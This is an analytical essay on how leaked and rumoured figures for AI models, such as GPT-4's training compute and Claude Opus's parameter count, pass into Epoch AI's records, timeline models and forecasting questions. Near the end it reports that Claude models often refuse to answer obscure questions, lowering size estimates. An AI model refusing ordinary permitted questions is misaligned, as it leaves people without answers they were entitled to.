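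This method doesn't rely on leaks, so it can provide separate evidence about a leaked figure, but its estimates are rough. When Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models, the average error was a factor of 2.2, and 90 percent of errors were between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, while one for Llama 3 405B was about a third too low. Developers also learn to get better scores from the same compute, so the method can overestimate how much a new model used. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models, which do much of their calculation while answering.

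A researcher who used benchmark-based estimates to study how scores depend on compute would partly recover the curves used to produce them. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates from such analyses, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

Each record has a label for its uncertainty. The last two columns of this table apply the labels to GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

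| Label | Typical basis | 90 percent band | Band for GPT-4's figure | Chance that GPT-4 exceeds 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | The developer reports the figure or everything needed to calculate it | 3 times higher or lower | 7.0 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 87% |
| Likely | Some details are ambiguous | 10 times higher or lower | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 70% |
| Speculative | Credible ranges stand in for unreported details | 31 times higher or lower | 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 64% |

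GPT-4 is Epoch AI's own example of a Speculative record, because of the secondhand reports behind its figure.

That band seems too wide for GPT-4. Its lower end is below the compute of Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model, and its upper end is above the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 3, which came out almost two years later. Few people who follow the subject would consider either extreme likely. The label describes a class of poorly documented records, and a forecaster who knows more about one of them can reasonably use a narrower band. The label also reflects whichever is least certain of parameters, data set size and training compute, so the compute figure can be more certain than the label suggests.

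Epoch AI hasn't always labelled its GPT-4 estimate the same way. In its mid-2025 list of very large models, it labels the same estimate "low-precision" and uses "speculative" mostly for models with no compute figure. Anyone who quotes a label therefore needs to say which scale it comes from.

### When the band crosses a legal threshold

Some laws base a developer's duties on training compute. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks" (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). GPT-4's Speculative band extends from well below that threshold to well above it. Someone who knew only Epoch AI's figure and label could conclude only that GPT-4 was probably above the threshold, with about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

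The EU doesn't have to rely on such estimates. The Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, so its uncertainty about its own model should be far smaller than a factor of 31. Outside estimates can still help identify a developer that may have failed to notify the Commission, but they can't establish whether it did.

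One entry in the mid-2025 list shows how a rumour about one company's model can affect the estimate for another's. Inflection, a smaller developer, said that its Inflection-2.5 had used 40 percent of GPT-4's training compute. By Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ instead, because Inflection had reported that figure for the previous version and the new one performed better. Inflection presumably had no access to OpenAI's records. If it relied on the leak for GPT-4's compute, the 40 percent is also partly a rumour, even though Inflection was describing its own model.

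### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A forecaster may care more about which of two models used more compute than about the exact figures. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) tries to answer that question for two models with no published figures.

Developers divide training compute between pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, and post-training, which refines its behaviour. Most models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods for reasoning models that worked much better. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute by a factor of ten and keep the same performance. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million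 and $2 million, saving about 90%.

This explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on less compute, but OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got even better results. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time, because the larger model would have required more experiments and post-training data, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 for well over a year. Epoch thinks OpenAI therefore took a smaller model and pushed post-training as far as it could.

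Very little of the data behind estimates of training compute comes from press reports. Epoch AI used The Information's projections of OpenAI's spending to estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI had to make an assumption even for the 2024 figure. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion a year for research costs spread over "several" years, which Epoch AI took to mean two.

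These spending figures also suggest that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. The claim about the final training runs depends on inferences about methods, costs and deadlines. These inferences give good reason to think OpenAI had the means and motive to use less compute, but nobody outside the company observed it doing so. Epoch AI appropriately writes "likely".

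Confidence in the ranking depends on GPT-4.5's own training compute, for which Epoch AI has given conflicting figures. Its mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently from benchmark scores. For an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI instead estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. It based the cluster size on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and on another firm's estimate.

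An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost twice the listed figure. The middle of each range (about 63,000 chips and 122 days) gives 2.6 × 10²⁶, four times the listed figure.

GPT-4.5's disappointing reception could explain the gap. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. When a model scores badly for its compute, the benchmark method underestimates that compute. A fourfold error is also within the method's 90 percent range. The hardware estimate therefore seems more trustworthy, and Epoch AI says it has better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its FLOP.

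The choice of figure for GPT-4.5 affects how plausible it is that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-5 could have used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and still have used less. With the figure in the list, the claim would be false if GPT-5 used more than three times GPT-4's compute. The satellite evidence makes the claim more plausible, though it is not direct evidence about GPT-5.

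Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but OpenAI hasn't published its training compute, so the prediction remains unresolved. Even a published figure might not settle it, because developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and people disagree about whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

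### How the labels disappear

People who repeat these estimates often leave out the warnings attached to them. AIGazine's *Why OpenAI Trained GPT-5 With Less Compute Than GPT-4.5* credits Epoch AI but states that GPT-5 "actually used less total compute power". It drops the word "likely" and turns a claim about the final training run into one about total compute. If "total" includes experiments, Epoch AI believes GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5.

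GPT-4's figures have also lost their caveats as they were repeated. The leaked figure for training time was 90 to 100 days, which Epoch AI's documentation treats as a rough estimate from secondhand reports. Yet *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), a page on Epoch AI's own website, refers to "the 90 to 100 days it took to train the original GPT-4". A short note on the method mentions estimates, but the sentence readers are likely to quote has no caveat.

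Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* gave GPT-4 "an estimated $78 million worth of compute". According to Voronoi, a site for charts, Stanford worked with Epoch AI and calculated costs from training time, utilisation and the value of the hardware. OpenAI has published none of these for GPT-4, so the estimate very probably relies on the leaked figures. Those figures imply about 57 million chip-hours, so $78 million would work out to a plausible $1.37 per chip-hour. Voronoi also writes that "it cost over $78 million to train GPT-4", which presents the middle of a wide range as a minimum.

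A year later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put the carbon emissions from training GPT-4 at 5,184 tons. OpenAI has never published the hardware or training time needed for this calculation, so no outsider could have achieved four-digit accuracy. HackerNoon's *The Next Era of AI* goes furthest, listing the leaked figures for experts, chips, tokens and compute (2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP) as if they were official specifications.

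Copying can also make one source look like two. *Report on Frontier Model Training* refers to the compute used for GPT-4 "as estimated by Epoch and Semianalysis". But Epoch AI's website gives the training time as 90 to 100 days, exactly the range in the SemiAnalysis leak. A forecaster who averaged the two estimates would in effect be counting the leak twice.

Writers can attribute a rumoured figure carefully in a few words. Transformer introduces its figures for the number of chips and days with "leaked data analysed by research org SemiAnalysis suggests". It also discloses that the article's author had copy-edited the Epoch AI piece, a key source, so readers know not to count the article as a separate opinion on GPT-5.

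The layout of a database makes warnings about a figure easier to lose. Epoch AI keeps each compute figure in one column and the confidence label, estimation method and notes in others, so anyone who copies only the compute column leaves them out. Epoch AI marks each Speculative record with a small question mark on the graph in *AI Models*, and says on the page that some of the numbers may come from leaked sources. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, describes the figures as estimates from the AI literature, "albeit with some uncertainty". It applies that caveat equally to models with published training details and to models without them, such as GPT-4.

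### Should a dataset include unverified figures?

A strict dataset would leave out any figure that the developer hasn't published or that nobody can calculate from published details. The mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP shows how much that would change:

| Models included | Number above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| High-precision estimates only | 9 |
| High- and low-precision estimates | 23 |
| All models on the list | 33 |
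| All of these, plus 22 that Epoch AI couldn't rule out | 55 |

None of the nine high-precision models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A graph of only these nine would therefore show companies that disclose more, and readers could mistake it for a picture of the whole industry. Wan and colleagues found that the developers with the highest compute tend to disclose the least, so leaving out unverified figures would mainly remove the models with the most training compute.

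There is still a good case for the strict policy of excluding leaked figures. A wrong figure distorts a trend most at its end, which is where leaked figures for new models usually go. Suppose a well-documented model used 3 × 10²³ FLOP three years before GPT-4. If GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Using total parameters by mistake raises the GPT-4 estimate to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the annual growth factor to 7.8. Many questions also don't require data on the largest models. A researcher studying how performance depends on compute, for example, is better off with fewer models and reliable numbers.

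Unverified figures can also influence which other models get into a dataset. Epoch AI looked for candidates for its list among models whose benchmark scores were at least as high as the lowest score among GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, three models it described as "known" to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Only Inflection-2 had a compute figure from its developer. The effect is probably limited, because GPT-4 sets the cutoff only on benchmarks where it scored lowest of the three.

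Epoch AI's policy is to include rumoured figures, with labels and wide uncertainty ranges. The best argument for this is that a rough figure is still informative. Training compute varies so much between models that an estimate within a factor of 31 rules out most of the possibilities. Errors of a factor of two or three in single records will also largely cancel out in a trend fitted to hundreds of models, if they are independent.

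That condition often fails. Epoch AI's list describes Claude 3 Opus as similar to GPT-4 in training compute and compares Inflection-2.5 with GPT-4 directly. If the GPT-4 leak was wrong, several records could be wrong in the same direction, and separate uncertainty bands around each record don't show this.

Publishing results with and without the doubtful figures lets readers see how much depends on them. In its forecast of how many models will pass various compute thresholds, Epoch AI made a similar check for missing data. Its dataset had 70 notable base models from 2023, but only 44 with a compute figure. It extrapolated both series:

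| Year | All notable models | Models with a compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, actual | 70 | 44 |
| 2025, extrapolated | 88 | 61 |
| 2030, extrapolated | 155 | 140 |

Epoch AI considers the gap in 2030 small because its scenarios for that year range from 68 to 310 models. The gap would matter much more to a forecaster who wanted a number for 2025. The check covered missing figures rather than doubtful ones, but an analyst could test the doubtful ones by rerunning the forecast without the Speculative records.

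This approach shares a weakness with the other two. The version without doubtful figures has its own bias because it omits the largest models, even though it looks more cautious. People can also quote whichever version they prefer.

The choice should probably depend on what someone is publishing. A database should include the figures and label them, since users can remove a record but can't add one that is missing. It should also name the source of each figure, so users can tell which records depend on the same leak. An analyst who publishes a result should show both versions whenever the difference would change the conclusion. This applies to the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which could be 9, 33 or 55. When several records depend on the same figure, the analyst should also change that figure and recalculate them together. For instance, if GPT-4 used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Inflection's 40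 percent was accurate, Inflection-2.5 used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the threshold.

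## Rumoured figures in timeline models and forecasting questions

A timeline model is a calculation that estimates when AI will reach some milestone. Some timeline models take the training compute of today's largest AI models as an input, so a leaked figure can change the date they estimate. Forecasting questions depend on unverified figures through the rules that decide the answer.

### How an error moves a date

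Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Suppose compute grows by a factor g each year, and a forecaster's figure for the latest model is wrong by a factor k. The date when compute reaches a fixed threshold is then wrong by

years = log k / log g

An overestimate makes the date too early and an underestimate makes it too late:

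| Error in the latest model's compute | Growth of 4x a year | Growth of 5x a year | Growth of 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 5 times | 1.2 years | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 31 times | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.9 years |

(The last row is the error that Epoch AI allows in either direction for a Speculative record.)

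The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of when it published the growth rate was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from there, the first model to use 10²⁷ FLOP would arrive in December 2025. But Transformer reported that other estimates for xAI's largest run were closer to 10²⁶ FLOP. It also reported that some people thought xAI had already reached 10²⁷, which Transformer called dubious. Starting from 10²⁶ moves the projected date to December 2026.

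The error can do more damage if the forecaster also estimates the growth rate from the same data. Take a six-year series of seven models, one a year, whose compute really grew 5 times a year. The figure for the last model is ten times too high. A line through only the first and last models makes the yearly factor too high by 10^(1/6), or 1.47. A regression, which fits a line to all seven, makes it too high by 10^(3/28), or 1.28. The table shows how long each method says it will take to reach 1,000 times the last model's true compute:

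| Method | Yearly growth | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | 5.0x | 4.3 |
| Tenfold error, growth rate known from elsewhere | 5.0x | 2.9 |
| Tenfold error, line through the endpoints | 7.3x | 2.3 |
| Tenfold error, regression | 6.4x | 3.1 |

The regression comes closest to the correct date, even though its growth rate is wrong, because the other six models lower its estimate of current compute, making it 2.9 times too high instead of ten times.

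An error in the rumoured figure for GPT-4's compute sometimes cancels out. A forecaster who thinks a milestone needs 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, and who knows the growth rate from other data, will expect the milestone 4.3 years after GPT-4, regardless of how much compute GPT-4 used.

### Models that start from compute

The oldest timeline models estimate how much compute human-level AI would need, using the brain as a guide, and when developers will have that much. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reviews this approach. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the compute needed to train something like a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and gave a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE kept this kind of compute requirement and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development.

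Davidson's model originally gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updating the inputs moved the date about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The compute requirement matters as much as the compute of current models, and it is much harder to check. *GATE* (2025) lets users set their own requirement for full automation. Raising it tenfold delays the date as much as finding that today's models used a tenth of the assumed compute.

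Forecasts about the number of large models depend even more directly on outside estimates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds, using more than 450 entries from Epoch AI's database. An error in a leaked figure can therefore affect both the data and the forecast.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the computing-power supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. It starts from chip production and projects that the leading company's compute will grow by a factor of 3.4 each year. Dean uses unverified claims in the section on how OpenAI used its chips, and he labels that section "exploratory and uncertain".

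For instance, Dean assumes that a reported OpenAI model called Orion was equivalent to a dense model with 2 trillion parameters. He imagines OpenAI running 5 trillion tokens through it in 2024 to produce training data. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 8 percent of the 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP he allows for such data. If Orion was twice as large, the share would be 16 percent. A rumour about Orion's size therefore has little effect on this part of the forecast.

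The leaked size of GPT-4 may matter more. Dean expects training runs in early 2027 to use about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, and "naively" predicts a model with roughly 10 trillion active parameters. He doesn't show the calculation. A common rule is that the best model size grows with the square root of compute, and applying it to the leaked 280 billion active parameters gives about 9 trillion. The better-known total of 1.8 trillion parameters would give 57 trillion, so he probably used the leaked active count or something close to it.

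Ordinary mistakes can be larger than errors in rumours. Dean compares a reported $5.4 billion of computing costs at OpenAI in 2024 with an estimated $100 million for training GPT-4 in 2022, which he assumes was 20 to 40 percent of that year's compute spending. He concludes that spending grew by a factor of 11 to 22 a year, but that is the increase over two years. The yearly factor is 3.3 to 4.6. The mistake doesn't seem to affect his projections, which use a factor of 3.4 instead.

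### Models that start from results

Newer timeline models mostly extrapolate what AI systems can do. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Neither measure requires knowing a model's size or training compute.

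The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, uses both measures in its current model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated the date in three ways, from time horizons, from revenue and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI. The group gives most weight to uplift. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

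months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, uses an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months.

Some of these inputs are unverified claims, though none is a parameter count. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Starting from 4 instead of 2 would bring the milestone forward to 13 months, and starting from 1.5 would delay it to 26. Outsiders can't check the survey, and Kokotajlo suspects that employees exaggerate. If they always exaggerate by the same proportion, the doubling time will still be right, although today's level will be too high. But an earlier survey's figure of 1.25 was the median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the April figure is a geometric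 mean, so some of the apparent growth may come from that change.

Revenue figures can also come from unnamed sources, but their usual errors have little effect on the forecast date. The AI Futures Project assumes that the leading company's revenue currently grows 5 to 7 times a year. At 6 times a year, the 2 percent error typical of press reports on Anthropic's past quarters would move the date by four days. Confusing annualised revenue with revenue for the year made one figure for Anthropic more than 2.5 times too high, and an error of that size would move the date by about six months.

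| Model or measure | Main inputs | Where unverified claims enter |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, Full Takeoff Model, GATE | Compute requirement, spending, chips, algorithms | Compute and spending at closed developers |
| AI 2027 compute forecast | Chip production and each company's share | OpenAI's costs and use of chips, size of Orion |
| METR's time horizon | Results on tasks that people have also done | No claims about size |
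| Epoch Capabilities Index | Benchmark scores | No claims about size |
| AI Futures Project, coding uplift | Uplift today, its doubling time | Anthropic's staff surveys, a private estimate |
| AI Futures Project, revenue | Revenue and the Capabilities Index | Press reports from unnamed sources |

The AI Futures model still uses compute to estimate how fast progress will continue. Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, calls those inputs "somewhat rough" and says they don't account precisely for a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that could speed up progress in 2026.

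Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, and it made him slightly more confident. The agreement seems to justify only a small update, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and one of them saw the simplified uplift result before choosing his own parameters. The methods also share assumptions about future compute.

Changes in how a timeline model works can matter more than any single input. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, improvements to the group's modelling delayed its median date for full coding automation by about three to five years during 2025, more than new evidence did. By the table above, a tenfold error in the latest AI model's compute would shift that date by less than a year and a half. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median then moved earlier, from late 2029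 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon measurements.

### The reports of a slowdown in late 2024

In late 2024, news reports said that AI companies were getting too little from ever larger pre-training runs, and headlines declared that scaling was dead. The reports described unreleased models, so outsiders couldn't test the claims. Transformer says that GPT-4.5's disappointing launch in February 2025 seemed to support the reports and added to doubts inside AI companies about scaling. GPT-5 then probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which looked like further support.

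Forecasters who had shortened their timelines because pre-training kept producing gains had good reason to lengthen them again. Suppose a forecaster expected a milestone in four years and thought 60 percent of progress came from pre-training. If the reports persuaded this forecaster that pre-training's contribution would halve, they would expect progress to continue at 70 percent of its old pace and the milestone to take 5.7 years.

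Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before, and that METR's time horizons had grown 40 percent faster since October 2024. At the first of those rates, the forecaster's four years would have shrunk to about two. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scored 142 on the index, while GPT-4.5, released two months later, scored 137.

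So the reports could have been right about pre-training and still have misled people about AI progress. Either a shortage of chips or shrinking returns could also explain what they described. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many for experiments and customers. A shortage would slow pre-training only until new data centres opened, but shrinking returns would continue.

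Forecasters could justify acting on the reports at once because they came months before the models did. After GPT-5's launch, The Information wrote that its readers had already known the improvement would be less impressive than earlier ones. However, the outlet was judging its own reporting, and how impressive the improvement looks depends on which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, only 3 points above o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, but 24 points above GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) calls GPT-5 a major leap over GPT-4 and attributes the disappointment to more frequent releases.

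The case for waiting is that several stories may have had the same few sources, and that new models would soon provide better evidence. That is a strong reason for a company to delay an expensive commitment, but a weaker one for a forecaster to delay, because a forecast is easy to revise. Forecasters would have done better to make a small change as soon as the reports appeared, and another when o1's results came out, than to ignore the reports or treat them as a forecast of AI progress in general.

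### Questions that resolve on a report or an estimate

Forecasting platforms resolve each question by a rule, and for closed models the rule often relies on a report or an outside estimate. The forecaster is then predicting what that source will publish. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. If the developer has made a statement, that decides the answer. Otherwise the administrators use Epoch AI's estimate, regardless of its confidence label.

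Suppose a model used 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its developer doesn't disclose the figure. If Epoch AI's estimates are centred on the truth and fall within a factor of 3 of it 90 percent of the time, there is a 37 percent chance that the estimate for this model will be above 10²⁷ and the question will resolve Yes. If the factor is 31, the chance is 46 percent. One estimate above 10²⁷ is enough for a Yes, so with three such models and independent errors, the chance is 75 percent even with a factor of 3. A forecaster who knew the true compute of all three models and confidently answered No would then probably be wrong.

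The RAND Forecasting Initiative will instead void the question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened in September 2025 had already used 10²⁷ FLOP. It would be enough for Epoch AI to double its figure for Grok 4.

Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* has a stricter rule, requiring confirmation from OpenAI, Microsoft, their executives, or employees who worked on the model. A journalist can relay the information but can't rely on rumours. The market stood at 93 percent. Its creator said it "resolves on reporting", so whoever reports the number also decides how to count the parameters in a mixture of experts. If no official figure appears, the creator plans to leave the market open until 2030.

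Manifold's *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt to train GPT-5?* accepts much weaker evidence, since a report in any reputable news source is enough. Its price of 15 percent does not mean that traders thought an abandoned run was unlikely. Suppose a trader put the chance of one at 45 percent, the chance that the press would report it at 30 percent, and the chance of a false report at 2 percent. The chance of a Yes is then

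0.45 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.15

One trader made the same point, writing that the public would be unlikely to find out about an abandoned attempt.

Market prices can also reflect the rumours that a forecaster wants to test. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have fewer parameters than GPT-4?*, which stood at 28 percent, compares two sizes that OpenAI has never published. In the comments, traders start from the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and use prices and discounts to estimate GPT-5's size. Anyone who already believes the leak and treats the market as separate evidence counts the leak twice. One trader asked whether the market would ever resolve, and another replied that details might leak.

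A resolution rule based on an official decision can fail for reasons unrelated to any AI model. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked about a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasters gave a yes resolution a 90 percent chance, but Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day the US administration changed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 and Grok 4 both passed the threshold later that year.

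### When a rumour is worth checking

A rumoured figure is worth checking when its plausible range could change the forecast enough to affect a decision. A simple test is to run the forecast with the lowest plausible figure and again with the highest. If both results lead to the same decision, the forecaster can leave the rumour unresolved.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows how much a check could be worth. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't, so lower is better. If learning whether a rumour is true would leave the forecast at either a or b, and the rumour has probability p, the expected improvement is

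p × (1 − p) × (a − b)²

Suppose a rumour has a 30 percent chance of being true in both of these cases:

| Forecast | If the rumour is true | If it is false | Expected score without checking | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capability milestone by 2030 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.248 | 0.005 |
| A model passing a compute threshold | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.248 | 0.053 |

The check is worth about 11 times as much in the second case, although the rumour is equally doubtful in both. These figures assume that the check establishes whether the rumour is true, and a check that only corroborates it is worth less.

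The forecaster also has to check the figure that matters most to the question. Not knowing what share of GPT-6 Astra's parameters is active leaves a 34-fold range in its estimated training compute. That range is equivalent to 2.2 years of fivefold annual growth, and it includes the RAND threshold. Learning the active share would therefore help more than confirming the rumoured total of 10 trillion parameters. For the RAND question, finding out how Epoch AI plans to estimate Astra's compute would help even more. Extrapolating METR's time horizons doesn't require any of these figures.

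## The kinds of evidence combined on one claim: the size of Claude Opus

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk wrote that his company's current Grok model had 0.5 trillion parameters, making it half the size of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and a tenth the size of Claude Opus. These ratios imply about 1 trillion parameters for Sonnet and 5 trillion for Opus, but Musk didn't say which versions he meant or what he based the comparison on.

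### What Musk claimed

Musk's three claims need separate grades. He runs the company that makes Grok, so his figure of 0.5 trillion parameters for Grok counts as confirmation from the developer. His figures for Sonnet and Opus are a rival's claims about models he doesn't control.

He most likely meant Opus 4.6, a recent release at the time. But a figure can circulate for months before an executive repeats it, so this one may originally have described an earlier Opus, or even another model. About two weeks before he made the claim, Anthropic's leaked drafts had described the unreleased Claude Mythos as larger than any Opus, and someone could easily have attached a figure for Mythos to the better-known name. The rumoured figure of 10 trillion parameters moved between two OpenAI models in much the same way.

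The versions of Opus may also differ in size, so a figure for one may not apply to the next. Li compared versions by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, which models that share weights often do. Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions that both missed. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so on none of 15, which suggests that Anthropic retrained the model between those versions. The samples are small, though, and retraining doesn't have to change a model's size.

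Musk presumably meant total parameters. If Opus activates the same share of its parameters as Qwen4-Max or MiniMax-M4, a total of 5 trillion would mean 120 to 150 billion active ones. "Half" and "a tenth" are round fractions, so someone who knew that Opus had 4 or 6 trillion parameters might still have called Grok a tenth of its size. The claim is therefore best read as about 4 to 6 trillion.

### Musk's access and interests

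Musk could have learned the real figure from someone who had worked at Anthropic or from a supplier that both companies use. His engineers could have estimated it from outside, or he could have repeated a rumour. Nothing he wrote indicates which. He has no public track record on the sizes of competitors' models, and his missed dates for Grok 5 are little evidence of whether he knows Anthropic's parameter counts.

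A rival can have reason to overstate or understate a model's size, but the context here suggests overstatement. Musk was comparing his small model with larger ones, and a bigger Opus makes Grok look more efficient. His company was still promoting Grok's efficiency in July, when he described Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The day before the April claim, he had announced that the company was training models of up to 10 trillion parameters. A very large Opus would also have helped to explain why the current Grok was behind and why the next one might catch up.

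In LatestLY's *‘Claude Opus 4.5 Is Outstanding’*, he praises the model's pre-training while insisting that Grok is better at logic. His praise makes malice a less likely explanation for the figure, but he would still have had the same commercial reason to exaggerate.

### Who only repeated him

In an online discussion of model sizes, one commenter wrote that Musk had "disclosed" Grok's size and "estimated" the sizes of Sonnet and Opus. This is more accurate than calling all three figures disclosures, because Musk can look up only Grok's size. But "estimated" suggests that he or his staff worked out the other two, which he hadn't said. The commenter also converted his fractions into "~1T" and "~5T", so a reader who sees "Opus, 5T" in a later post can't tell that the figure came from a rival's rough comparison.

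Any later report that gives 5 trillion for Opus without naming another source has probably copied Musk and adds little as evidence.

Anthropic's disclosures don't establish the size of Claude Opus. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the later Claude Opus 5, still lists the parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. Anthropic routinely withholds these details, so their absence is not evidence for or against 5 trillion parameters.

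### What outside measurements show

Li's test of obscure facts seemed at first to confirm Musk's claim. The April version put Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion parameters and Grok 4.20 at 540 billion, both within 8 percent of Musk's figures. The revised version no longer supports him on Opus:

| Model | Size according to Musk | Li's revised estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 trillion | 0.69 trillion | 0.22–2.2 trillion |
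| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 trillion | 0.77 trillion | 0.24–2.5 trillion |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 0.50–5.1 trillion |

(The Claude versions are the likeliest ones for Musk to have meant.)

Musk's figure for Opus is just inside the range. On Li's revised line, a model with 5 trillion parameters should score about 83 percent, roughly what GPT-5.5 scored, but Opus 4.6 scored 75 percent. Musk also put Opus at ten times the size of Grok, while Li's estimates put it at 2.3 times.

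Given the method's own error range, the April estimate favoured 5 trillion parameters over 2 trillion by 2.9 to 1. The revised estimate favours 2 trillion over 5 trillion by 3.5 to 1. Neither ratio is large, and multiplying them would count the same benchmark twice.

Li's April estimate wasn't calculated from Musk's earlier claim, because he fitted his line only to open models, but the claim could still have affected his choices about scoring. He also reported the higher of two results for Opus 4.6. The lower one, obtained when the model answered without reasoning first, was 2.4 trillion, according to Benjamin and Lawrence. Nothing shows that Musk's figure influenced either choice, and Li later published a revision in which the two figures no longer matched. The original match was more likely chance, helped by the scoring floor that inflated the largest estimates.

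Musk's figure may also depend on this kind of measurement. If his engineers tested Claude's knowledge themselves, their result could share some of Li's errors.

The main reason to doubt the lower estimate is that the revised scoring is biased against models that often refuse to answer, as Claude models do. Without reasoning, the estimates for Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 are 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the decline to refusals, not to shrinking models. Refusals have lowered other Claude scores by far more than the 8 points between Opus 4.6's score and the score expected for a model of the size Musk gave.

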